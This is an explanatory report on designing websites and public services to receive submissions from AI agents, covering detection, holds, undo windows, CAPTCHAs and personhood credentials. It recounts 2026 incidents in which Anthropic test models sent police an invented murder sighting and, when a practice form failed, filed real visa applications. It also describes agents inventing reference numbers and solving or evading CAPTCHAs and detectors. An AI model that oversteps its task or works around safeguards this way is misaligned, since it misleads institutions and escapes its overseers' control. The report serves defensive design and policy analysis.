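# Designing receiving systems and websites for submissions made by AI agents

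## What a receiving system can do about a submission made by an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to take actions, such as filling in a web form or placing an order, with some independence from the person it works for. Agents now do these things on websites that companies and public bodies designed for people. A submission is a request that an agent sends, such as a form, order, application, complaint or payment. The receiving system is the website, portal or interface that accepts the submission, together with the organisation that runs it. The user is the person the agent acts for, and the operator is the company that runs the agent and controls its keys and servers. When a shopper asks Muse, Meta's personal agent, to buy a coat, the shopper is the user and Meta is the operator.

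Agents still account for a tiny part of web traffic. Microsoft's web-analytics service, Clarity, counted 497,870 sessions involving agents and about 546.4 million human sessions on 979 shopping sites on 28 November 2026, the Saturday after Black Friday (*What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026*, 2026). That is roughly one agent session for every 1,100 human sessions. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found a higher share, 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, but the data come from a young detection service with a few dozen customers.

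It is less clear how much these agents submit. About half of the agent sessions in the holiday data included some action, such as adding an item to the cart, but only 10,251 of roughly 5.1 million sessions between 18 and 30 November had a detected purchase. An earlier Microsoft study, covering August and September, found a checkout event in 25.21% of agent sessions, compared with 14.65% of human sessions. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, cautions that Microsoft's software infers checkout events partly from button text and cannot separate the agent's clicks from those of a user who takes over at login or payment.

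### How agents reach a site

The most general route for an agent's submission is the ordinary web page. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes a loop in which software sends the current state of the page to the language model as page structure, a screenshot or both. The model returns an action, such as clicking a button or entering text in a field. An automation program carries out that action in a real browser, and the loop repeats with the changed page. The browser may run on the user's own computer or on a machine in a data centre.

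An agent can bypass the page by using a programming interface (API), which accepts structured data at an address set aside for programs, usually with a key tied to a registered account. There are also protocols made for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, lets an agent discover which functions a service offers and call them in a fixed format, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent pass work to another. Routes with a key or a login let the receiving system set a quota for each account and revoke access. But Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, note that keys and authorisation servers take engineering effort and constant upkeep, probably too much for most small sites. Many small sites accept submissions only through the page.

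An AI agent's submission through the web page can look human to the server because a real browser makes the request and runs the page's scripts. The browser's user-agent string, the text giving its name and version, is often the generic one for Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome. If the browser runs on the user's computer, the request also comes from an ordinary home connection.

Agents that run in the cloud are easier to spot. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome traced 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests to cloud and content-delivery networks. In the same sample, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, and 81% of those went to forms.

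Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The index predates Muse's full release in September 2026, so these proportions may have changed.

Two experiments tested whether a site can recognise agents that do not identify themselves. Wang and colleagues had seven agents book flights, shop and post in a forum on a purpose-built website, with 1,000 trials per agent, and compared them with 56 students doing the same tasks. The agents handled the page differently from people. For example, some pasted text whole instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse. A classifier that used these traces detected all seven agents, while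 the commercial defence tested, from the web-security company Cloudflare, detected one. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, distinguished all six agents they tested from people by combining traces from the network connection, the request and the browser. Trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to detect.

These results show that detection is currently possible for a handful of products. They are weaker evidence that a public office could safely refuse every submission a classifier flags. People who dictate their answers or move between fields with a keyboard may also enter text in blocks and never use a mouse, and a comparison group of undergraduates provides little evidence of how often the classifier would mistake such people for agents. If the office refuses a submission because of a false positive, it may deny a person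 a service they have a right to.

### From page load to committed record

Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a resident's parking permit. The agent's browser requests the page, and the council's server returns a form. At this stage the council can attempt identification, which means establishing that the visitor is an agent and which operator or user it is acting for. The council can ask for a login or a signed request, publish rules for agents, direct them to an API, or refuse them. Refusing an agent this early takes almost no processing, but the council has the least information to base the decision on because it has not yet received the submission.

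Once the agent submits the form, the council can count submissions from each source and throttle them, which means limiting how many a source may make in a given time, such as one permit application per household per week. The council can also show a summary and ask for confirmation, or send a code to the user's phone. Each of these measures adds friction, which is any money, time or effort that the receiving system requires for a submission.

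If the form passes its checks, the server writes a record to a database, but this does not yet grant the permit. The commit is the moment when a submission takes effect and can no longer simply be dropped. Here, it happens when the council issues the permit or charges the card, and the council has some control over how long after receipt that is. Until then, it can keep the application on hold, received but without effect. It can also offer an undo window, a fixed period in which the user can withdraw or reverse the application with little or no penalty. After the window closes, the council can only take a compensating action, such as a refund, which offsets the original action without erasing it. Database engineers have developed methods for this stage, including two-phase commit and sagas, which a later section explains.

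Parking permits are relatively easy to delay or reverse. A report of a burglary in progress has to take effect within minutes, so the system can't hold it for a day, and nothing done afterward can recover the time of officers who have already driven to the address. The less a receiving system can delay or reverse a submission's effects, the more it has to rely on what it does before accepting the submission.

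### Mistakes, recklessness and misuse

In 2026 Anthropic's models filed a false police tip and visa applications, cases that the next section examines. Harmful submissions can have different causes, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

An agent's honest mistake, such as picking the wrong parking zone or misreading a date, is the easiest to handle because both the agent and the user are willing to help correct it. The agent can identify itself, the council can notify the user, and the user can cancel within the undo window. The notice must reach the user, because if the confirmation page appears only in the agent's browser, the agent may confirm its own misreading.

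Reckless pursuit of a task is different because the agent treats safeguards as obstacles to get around. An agent told to get an appointment this week might book every free slot and leave the user to choose. If the form requires a reference number that the agent doesn't have, it might invent one. The user may not know about either action. Another confirmation box will do little to stop an agent that clicks through boxes to finish its task. A cap of one open booking per person prevents it from booking every slot, and holding the submission gives staff time to find the invented number.

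An undo window that only the sender can use does not help against deliberate misuse, because the user wants the harm. Someone who directs an agent to file a hundred false complaints about a neighbour will not cancel them, so either the receiving system or the neighbour must be able to trigger a reversal. Caps are also less effective, because a determined user can open more accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities to defeat a system that treats each identity as a separate person.

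### Which measures depend on honesty

Self-identification and published rules work only if both the operator and the agent comply. The standard example of a published rule is robots.txt, a text file introduced in 1994 that lists the pages a site wants automated visitors to avoid, but nothing enforces it. Marro and colleagues divide agents into compliant ones, which would follow a site's policies if they could read them, and rule-breaking ones, and suspect that many are compliant. If they are right, clear rules would let sites concentrate their blocking on the rest. The history of robots.txt gives this some support, since the large search engines have generally obeyed it. However, operators that collect web content in bulk often ignore the file, and Fayolle and colleagues cite evidence that web agents often do too.

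A cryptographic signature is harder to fake than a user-agent string, and a valid one is good evidence of where a request came from. But operators choose whether to sign their agents' requests, and people's browsers do not sign requests this way, so a receiving system can infer very little from a missing signature.

Holds, caps and undo windows work without the agent's cooperation. A 24-hour hold applies equally to a person, a well-behaved agent and an agent posing as a person. Because agents can pose as people, the receiving system cannot easily limit the hold to agents, so people who fill in the form by hand must wait too. Capping submissions per network address works poorly because, as Fayolle and colleagues found, bots rotate addresses easily. Capping them per account or verified person works better, but requires the receiving system to identify the user, even if it does not detect whether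 an agent filled in the form.

Refusing agents outright harms some people. Marro and colleagues warn that blanket blocking also stops accessibility tools and other useful automation, and for someone who cannot manage a form alone, turning away the agent may amount to turning away the applicant. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's right of access, with rate limits and standard identification in place of blocking. The principle is attractive for public services, but it leaves open how strict the rate limit should be. The time it takes to fill in a form limits how many submissions a person can make, and an agent with the same right of access can send far more.

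### The case for safeguards outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the general argument for such measures in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Most safety research, they observe, tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow instructions or resist manipulation. They consider that work useful but insufficient, because manipulation remains hard to rule out and the parties that deal with an agent may need other assurance. Training one agent also does not settle how agents from different developers should deal with each other and with existing institutions. They compare measures outside the agent to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which improve safety by changing the road, whereas driver training changes the driver.

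They use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape its dealings with the world. They give it three functions.

- Attribution connects an action to someone who can answer for it. "Identity binding" ties an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate ties a car to its registered driver. The identity need not be public; a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when necessary, for example in legal proceedings.
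- Interaction covers the terms on which agents deal with others. One proposal is an "agent channel", a separate entrance for agents. A site could attract them to it with higher rate limits, and in an emergency could close it while people continue to use the ordinary page.
- Response means detecting harmful actions and remedying them, through incident reports and "rollbacks" that void or undo what an agent did.

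The proposals differ in how much they depend on adoption by others. An agent's identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, and an agent channel achieves little if most agents stay on the human page. Chan and colleagues single out rollbacks and "oversight layers" that let someone review and reject an agent's actions as useful immediately, even if few organisations adopt them. For a council with a small budget, this is a practical reason to start with holds and undo windows. However, the paper catalogues proposals and does not measure how well any of them would work on a live service.

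The main objection is that the council would have to build the hold, staff the queue and reverse the errors, even though it did not build the agent or choose to use it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that online merchants may find demand hard to predict if customers' agents undo orders at widely varying rates, and that reviewing requests for reversal takes labour. Easy reversal also creates moral hazard, because when someone else bears the loss, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents.

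They reply that the cost could be shifted in other ways. Rollbacks could be limited to users who pay an insurance premium or a share of each loss. Governments could also step in where the benefits outweigh the burden on business, as US federal law already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. The council also has to pay without a hold, because it must still deal with the wrongly issued permit later, when doing so is more expensive.

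Insurance suits a marketplace better than a public office. A shop can let customers cancel an order only if they have paid for cover, but a benefits agency cannot decently charge claimants to correct an error. If it wants to charge only those who use agents, it must first identify them. Chan and colleagues leave open the idea of making access to rollback depend on an agent's past reliability. This would return some of the cost to the operators whose agents make the most errors, but it too requires the receiving system to tell whose agents they are.

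## The false police tip and the visa applications filed by Anthropic's models in 2026

In 2026 the Philadelphia Police Department and the US State Department each received submissions from Anthropic's models without knowing that an agent had sent them. Anthropic told both in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is a model submitting "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, but the police issued a statement and a State Department official described the visa applications to reporters.

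### The police tip

The tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Anthropic had instructed it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, entering personal data or sending anything "destructive", but did not bar it from submitting forms.

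On 18 July one of the random pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about open homicide cases. At 11:27 pm the model sent a tip through the form on the page. The model began with "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. The model had invented the sighting, and the website did not describe the perpetrator.

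The email that should have alerted staff to the tip went to a spam folder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, while reviewing old test transcripts. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but Anthropic gives the date as 8 October, the day the two sides met. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), officers then found the tip in the department's records and the email still in the spam folder.

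### The visa applications

A State Department official said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas, which are for temporary stays (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The model used the public form on the department's website, submitting one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the applications to the department on 8 October, more than four months after the model submitted the first.

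*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, not use the department's website. When the practice page failed to load, or the model closed it, the model went to the live site and submitted incomplete applications. *Anthropic 通报一起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting, adds that this was an unreleased research model and not one of Anthropic's most advanced.

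Developers use practice copies of real forms so that an agent can fill in and send an application without anyone receiving it. An instruction such as "complete this application" is harmless on the copy, but on the original it leads the agent to submit a real application. In this test, nothing kept the model on the copy once the copy stopped working. If Anthropic had blocked every other web address, the test would have failed at the broken page and the model would not have filed a visa application.

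Anthropic also describes a simpler error. In a related test, it told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted the form, "expecting there to be an additional confirmation page". The button at the bottom of a form leads to a summary on some websites and submits the form on others. A receiving system can easily remove this ambiguity by showing a summary before every submission and labelling the last button with what it does, such as "Send this application now". This would also help people who click too early. It would not have stopped the police tip, because the model had made sending the tip its task.

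### What the receiving systems could see

The police received a first-person account with a real street name, no sender's name and no way to reply. Tip forms often accept anonymous information so that frightened witnesses will come forward, so the blank fields alone were not suspicious. The department could not tell that a language model had written the text, that Anthropic was running the model, or that the tip was part of a test.

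The sender of the tip asked the police to make contact but left no contact details, and referred to a description that was not on the page. A form could automatically detect the missing contact details and ask the sender to add them, which would help a real witness who had forgotten to leave a number. But an agent intent on finishing might invent a number, which would make the tip look more credible.

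ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. Without the reason, nobody outside the department can judge whether the filter would catch the next false tip, or how many genuine ones it catches. The filter might treat an anonymous message that a real witness sent late at night the same way. The false tip sat in the spam folder for more than eleven weeks, and a genuine one could have gone unread for just as long.

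The police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage, but they also said that no person had reviewed the tip. The tip had not reached that stage, so it did not test the safeguards. It would be better to hold every tip in a queue, marked as unverified, until a staff member has read it. This would still protect detectives from most nonsense, and someone would read a frightened witness's tip. The department would have to pay for the staff time, and staff would have to work through the queue quickly, because a sighting may lose its value within hours.

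The visa process already has a long hold between application and decision, since most applicants for a non-immigrant visa must pay a fee and attend an interview with a consular officer. Cross does not list what was missing from the 20 applications, and the State Department official did not say whether staff had rejected them or never reviewed them. Either way, incomplete applications with no real applicant were unlikely to lead to visas.

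The State Department handles millions of visa applications a year, so it had little reason to notice nineteen incomplete forms in a month. A limit on how many forms one source could send might have stopped some of the August applications, but it would not have stopped the one in May. It would be more worrying if an agent filed a complete application for a real person and got an answer wrong. The interview might expose the error, but the applicant might then have to explain a false statement to a visa officer.

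In Philadelphia, the problem was found by the operator rather than the receiving system. The same appears to be true of the visa applications, since the official's account begins with Anthropic's call. The discovery depended on Anthropic keeping the transcripts and later deciding to read them. By then, an undo window of a few days or weeks would have closed.

### Anthropic's explanation and changes

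Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish its task as instructed, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This fits the visa applications well, since the practice form was unavailable and the model completed the task somewhere else.

It fits the police tip less well, because nothing had blocked the model. Anthropic explains the tip separately, saying that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it adds that further analysis may change its view. If this is right, Claude was mistaken about where the text would go, and training it to stop at obstacles would not necessarily prevent the same mistake. Novaknown objects that a tip form cannot distinguish example content from testimony. That is correct, so the explanation, even if true,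 would not have helped a detective who had acted on the tip.

There was also no user to correct either error. These were test runs, so no applicant or witness was waiting for a response. The police form could not have sent anyone a confirmation with a link to cancel, because the contact fields were empty.

On the day it discovered the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated test responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police. In October it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

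Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the report during testing. It already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tooling would block an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also concedes that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, is not sufficient on its own, at least in the short term. Cutting off internet access is more dependable, but this works only for Anthropic's own tests, because agents sold to work on websites need that access.

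### The White House demand

On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had created five days earlier, responded in a statement that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", remedy any harm and work with the affected organisations to prevent a repeat. They called this process "not optional". Curi and colleagues observe that the statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it.

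The statement also did not define "immediately", which is the point in dispute in Philadelphia. Anthropic says it informed the police as soon as it completed its technical review. Novaknown replies that the company knew enough on 28 September to shut down the test, but did not tell the police for another nine days. Novaknown has the stronger argument. Anthropic could have sent a short provisional warning before finishing its review, and the nine-day delay would have mattered if the tip had reached detectives.

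However, faster disclosure would have shortened the delay only slightly, because a disclosure rule has no effect until someone finds the incident. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", but for most of that time Anthropic did not know about it either.

A receiving system can at least make an operator's warning easier to act on. It can publish an address for reports from operators and make sure someone reads them. It can also show a reference number after each submission. The number would then appear in the agent's transcript, so an operator who found a false tip months later could tell the police which record to remove.

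### From test runs to agents in use

These incidents are a poor basis for a forecast, because few users would ask an agent to invent tasks on random web pages, and the public cannot use the model that filed the visa applications. The report also can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it gives neither the number of incidents and transcripts nor the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. One false tip in a hundred runs would be alarming, but one in ten million might be tolerable for many kinds of form. Anthropic is still reviewing a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, so the list of cases may grow. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure and thought it showed the need for independent verification.

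Released products may also have protections that the tests lacked. Anthropic argued this in an earlier report about separate cybersecurity incidents, citing safeguards in its coding product and classifiers meant to detect cyberattacks. These may well help against hacking, but it is less clear that they would catch a politely worded message in a tip form, which contains nothing technically unusual.

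Other features of the tests do apply to ordinary use. Claude Haiku 4.5 is on sale, and the forms were the ones the public uses. Anthropic also offers products for this kind of work. Its *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser in which Claude opens and uses websites while the user does something else, so the user may not see the agent submit a form. The concerns also extend beyond Anthropic's models. The Transluce report *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seeking public data on government sites sometimes disregarded the sites' explicit usage rules.

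The minimal impact that Anthropic stresses is the finding that applies least well to other agents. The model had instructions not to enter personal data, which is probably why the tip had no name or phone number. An agent working for a real person would often have both, along with an address and perhaps a passport number. Its mistaken submission could be complete and plausible, so staff would have less reason to set it aside. If the police had been able to call the supposed witness, they might have spent time on the tip before learning that it was false.

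A real user who had asked for a visa would probably notice if the agent applied for the wrong one, but might never hear about a form the agent sent along the way without being asked. Anthropic could go back to the transcripts of its tests, whereas a customer who runs an agent at home may keep no record or never look at it. A police department therefore can't count on the operator to call about a false tip. It needs its own staff to check tips before they reach detectives and to look through the spam folder.

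## CAPTCHA and the attempt to tell people from programs

Websites have tried to keep programs out of their forms since the late 1990s, mostly with the CAPTCHA, a short test that should be easy for people and hard for programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In 1997 programs were sending web addresses in bulk to the search engine AltaVista through a form intended for website owners. Andrei Broder and colleagues built a filter that showed each visitor an image of distorted text, which people could read but the software of the time could not. In 2000 Udi Manber of Yahoo told researchers at Carnegie Mellon University that programs were joining chat rooms and pointing people to advertising sites. The researchers responded with Gimpy, which picked English words at random and distorted them.

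*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defined a CAPTCHA as an automated test that people can pass but current programs can't, and tied it to a problem that AI researchers had not yet solved. Anyone who wrote a program that passed reliably would also have solved that problem. The paper compared this to cryptography, where attempts to break codes have led to better methods of factoring large numbers.

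The comparison with cryptography fails when someone finds a faster attack. A cryptographer can switch to a longer key with almost no extra burden on honest users, but a CAPTCHA designer has to make the puzzle harder for people too. The test works only while there is some task that nearly everyone can do and no program can, and progress in AI leaves fewer such tasks.

### From distorted text to risk scores

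Von Ahn and others launched reCAPTCHA in 2007, which had visitors transcribe words from scanned books that software had failed to read. Google bought it in 2009. By 2014 automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Google then introduced reCAPTCHA v2, in which the visitor ticks a box beside "I'm not a robot". If the visitor's browsing history and mouse movements leave doubt, the visitor also has to pick out photographs that contain, for example, stairs or a motorcycle.

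reCAPTCHA v3, from 2018, shows no puzzle. It calculates a risk score from the way a visitor uses the site, and the website decides what to do with visitors on the wrong side of a threshold. It may refuse the form or fall back on a v2 puzzle. The visitor sees neither the score nor the reason for it.

In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browser history. They warn that people without a convincing browsing history may lose access to vital services. Someone who applies for a benefit on a library computer may therefore look more suspicious than an agent working in its user's everyday browser.

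### People and programs on the same puzzles

Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68. They paid 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types, and compared their results with those of the fastest attacks in earlier research.

| Type of puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Programs: time | Programs: accuracy |
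|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The programs' figures come from separate papers, so the people and the programs did not solve the same puzzles. For distorted text, people's "accuracy" is how often participants who saw the same image gave the same answer. Average agreement was 65%, or 85% if differences in capitalization are ignored. On the reCAPTCHA images, the program was only slightly more accurate than people and took about as long. In these results, the programs clearly outperformed people only on distorted text and hCaptcha.

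Plesner and colleagues compared a program with a person more directly, using reCAPTCHA v2's image puzzles. The service may show several puzzles before it lets a visitor through, so they counted the puzzles needed for each pass. Their finished program got through every time, whereas earlier programs had managed 68–71%. It needed 2.71 puzzles on average and a human volunteer needed 3.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). One volunteer's results on Google's demonstration page are weak evidence about people in general. But the program's perfect record shows that passing the puzzle is no longer evidence that a visitor is a person.

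### What current agents can solve

Plesner and colleagues built their program for one kind of puzzle, but general-purpose agents can now solve many kinds. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean web pages and 79% on pages with distracting content. It solved 62% on harder versions of five of the types. The other models averaged between 9% and 74% on the clean pages.

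In another test, Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags also matched a proper way of solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. How a visitor solves a puzzle may therefore be more informative than the answer. But the main results include no human score, so it is unclear how many people would fail the same check.

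By November 2026, Ding, Zhai and colleagues considered the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks largely solved. *TuringSpace* (2026), their paper, introduced 125 new puzzles that require understanding three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of them, in 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. The other 13 models each failed more than half.

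The gap is real, but a website could not rely on it for long. GPT-6 Astra solved 83% of the puzzles in a single run at its highest reasoning setting. Websites also usually let visitors try again. If a site picked a new puzzle at random each time, a model that solves 74% would get through within two attempts about 93% of the time, nearly as often as people do on their first attempt. Ding and colleagues also trained a small open model on puzzles from the same generator, and its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. The human score may overstate how well the public would do, since it comes from three of the authors, who had no time limit.

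These scores measure what models can do when they have permission. Ding and colleagues told the models that the user had authorised them to solve the puzzles, and prepared a further reassurance for Claude models that stopped to ask. In ordinary use, a cautious agent might stop at a CAPTCHA and hand control to its user, who can then check the form for the agent's mistakes before submitting it.

A reckless agent is more likely than a careful one to solve the puzzle and continue. A user who intends harm can tell an agent to solve it, or pay a business that employs people to solve CAPTCHAs. As models get better at these puzzles, CAPTCHAs will increasingly hold up careful agents while others get past.

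### Recognising agents by their behaviour

A website can also look at how a visitor uses the page. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that detected all seven agents they tested, and found typing especially informative. People left longer and much more irregular gaps between keystrokes, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Agents that typed left average gaps of less than a hundredth of a second. They also scrolled in jumps. Browser details, such as screen size and installed fonts, were less useful because several agents had identical ones.

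These habits come from the software that controls the browser, which developers can change. Instructions alone can also change some of them. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude switched to individual keystrokes. A site that relies on such signals will have to keep collecting new examples and retraining its classifier.

Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, also separated people from automated visitors on a test shopping site. All four of their classifiers correctly recognised every human visit, but there were only 24, from four people. A detector that wrongly flags 12% of human visits would still classify 24 independent visits correctly about one time in twenty. This is far too little evidence about false positives for a public office to rely on.

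*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a site already knows a visitor is an agent and tries to identify which language model controls it. In the study, 14 models carried out research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon while a script recorded the timing of their clicks, scrolls and keypresses. A classifier then used these recordings to identify the model. Its performance was measured with F1, which combines the share of a model's sessions it finds with how often it is right when it names that model. Scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96%, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

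The result depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. A classifier trained with one harness did little better than chance with another, although training on both restored the average score to between 74% and 81%. It was also much worse at detecting models it had not been trained on.

A council that discovers a hundred invented applications could use this method to look for a common source. It should not accuse an operator on the result alone, because the classifier may mistake an unfamiliar model for one it knows. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned that a malicious website could identify a visiting model and choose an attack that works on it. The method also intrudes on people's privacy, because a script that records keystrokes and mouse movements to catch agents records those of human visitors too.

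### Why an accurate detector still flags many people

Suppose a public office receives 100,000 submissions and 5% come from agents. Its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. It flags 4,750 of the 5,000 submissions from agents and 1,900 of the 95,000 from people. Of the 6,650 flagged submissions, 29% come from people.

The general formula for the human share of flagged submissions is

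f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

where p is the share of submissions that come from agents, d is the share of agents the detector catches, and f is the share of people it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

| Share of submissions from agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 95% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 1,900 | 29% |
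| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 2% |

The first row is close to the share of agent sessions that Microsoft counted on shopping sites in November 2026. An office with similar traffic would flag about 21 people for every agent. The office can't tell which row applies from the number of flags alone, so it needs to check how many submissions in a flagged sample came from people.

The office's response to a flag matters at least as much as the detector's accuracy. In the 5% case, if the office refuses flagged submissions, it turns away 1,900 people and still accepts 250 submissions from agents. If it instead sends applicants a message to confirm the request, most of those people lose a minute or two. Refusal might be reasonable for a comment on a shop's website, but it is hard to justify for a benefit claim.

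The 2% figure is also an average, and the errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. People who dictate or rely on a keyboard will probably do so on every visit, so the detector may flag them every time and never flag most other people. The average would not show this, so an office should test the detector with people who use assistive technology before relying on it.

### The cost to disabled and older people

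A visual puzzle excludes blind people unless the site offers an alternative, usually a recording of spoken words or numbers. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which a program solved up to 71% of audio CAPTCHAs, and report that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many a user can solve. The limit protects the site from programs, but it also restricts people who can't use the pictures. People who are both deaf and blind may be unable to use either version.

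Age makes a smaller difference, at least among people who finish. Searles and colleagues found that solving time increased by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or 4.5 seconds between the ages of 20 and 70. But only 58 of their 1,400 participants were 60 or older, and all were comfortable enough online to take paid work there. In a separate part of the study, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up, even though they would have been paid for finishing. If a claimant gives up, the office may never know that the CAPTCHA was the reason.

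Harder puzzles are likely to make this worse. Those in *TuringSpace* require good sight, control of a pointer and a sense of how objects fit together in space, so a puzzle that stops GPT-6 Astra might also stop someone recovering from a stroke.

### Proving that a person is present

Some proposals replace the puzzle with proof from a trusted source. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) argues for tools that distinguish real people online while preserving their privacy. In such a scheme, an issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential, then issues one that the person keeps on a phone. When a website requests proof, the phone shows cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is.

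The website can also receive a pseudonym that works only there, which lets it recognise the same person on a later visit and enforce a limit of, say, one application each. This would make it much harder for one person to create many accounts, which a CAPTCHA does little to prevent once programs can pass it. Another website would receive a different pseudonym, so the two could not match their records.

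The main objection is privacy. To make sure that nobody gets two credentials, the issuer must collect identity documents or something like a fingerprint, and a leak or misuse of those records could do serious harm. Once the system exists, websites that now accept anonymous visitors may start to require a credential. A frightened witness may not believe that the police cannot trace the credential, even if that is true.

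Supporters reply that the cryptography can prevent tracking even if the issuer and the website cooperate, and that people could choose among several issuers. If the software works as designed, this answers the worry about tracking well. It is less help to people who lack documents, don't own a suitable phone, or have reason to fear their government. A public service would still need to give them another way to reach it, such as by telephone or at a counter.

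Device attestation is easier to introduce because many phones and computers already contain the necessary chip. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and the device uses the key to prove that it is genuine and runs approved software. To protect privacy, an intermediary can check this proof and give the website an anonymous token that shows only that some device passed. However, the scheme lets manufacturers influence who can use the web, and may exclude people who have old devices or choose to run unapproved software.

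Device attestation also can't show whether a person or an agent filled in a form, because an agent running in the browser on its user's laptop is on a genuine device. A personhood credential has a similar weakness because its holder can let an agent use it, though the credential still limits how much the agent can send in that person's name.

### When a person has authorised the program

A CAPTCHA is meant to block every program. This made sense when the typical program was a script that posted advertisements, but it fits poorly when a resident has asked an agent to renew a parking permit. The council needs to know who the resident is, whether they approved this application, and whether they have already sent one. It can't learn any of this from a solved CAPTCHA, even if the resident solves it themselves before the agent fills in the rest of the form.

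Xu and Li reverse the test so that services made for agents can admit agents and keep out simple scripts, which can flood a service without the cost of running a language model. Each puzzle is a long report with a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models used about 1,650 tokens (pieces of text) per puzzle, an expense that would add up for someone sending millions of requests.

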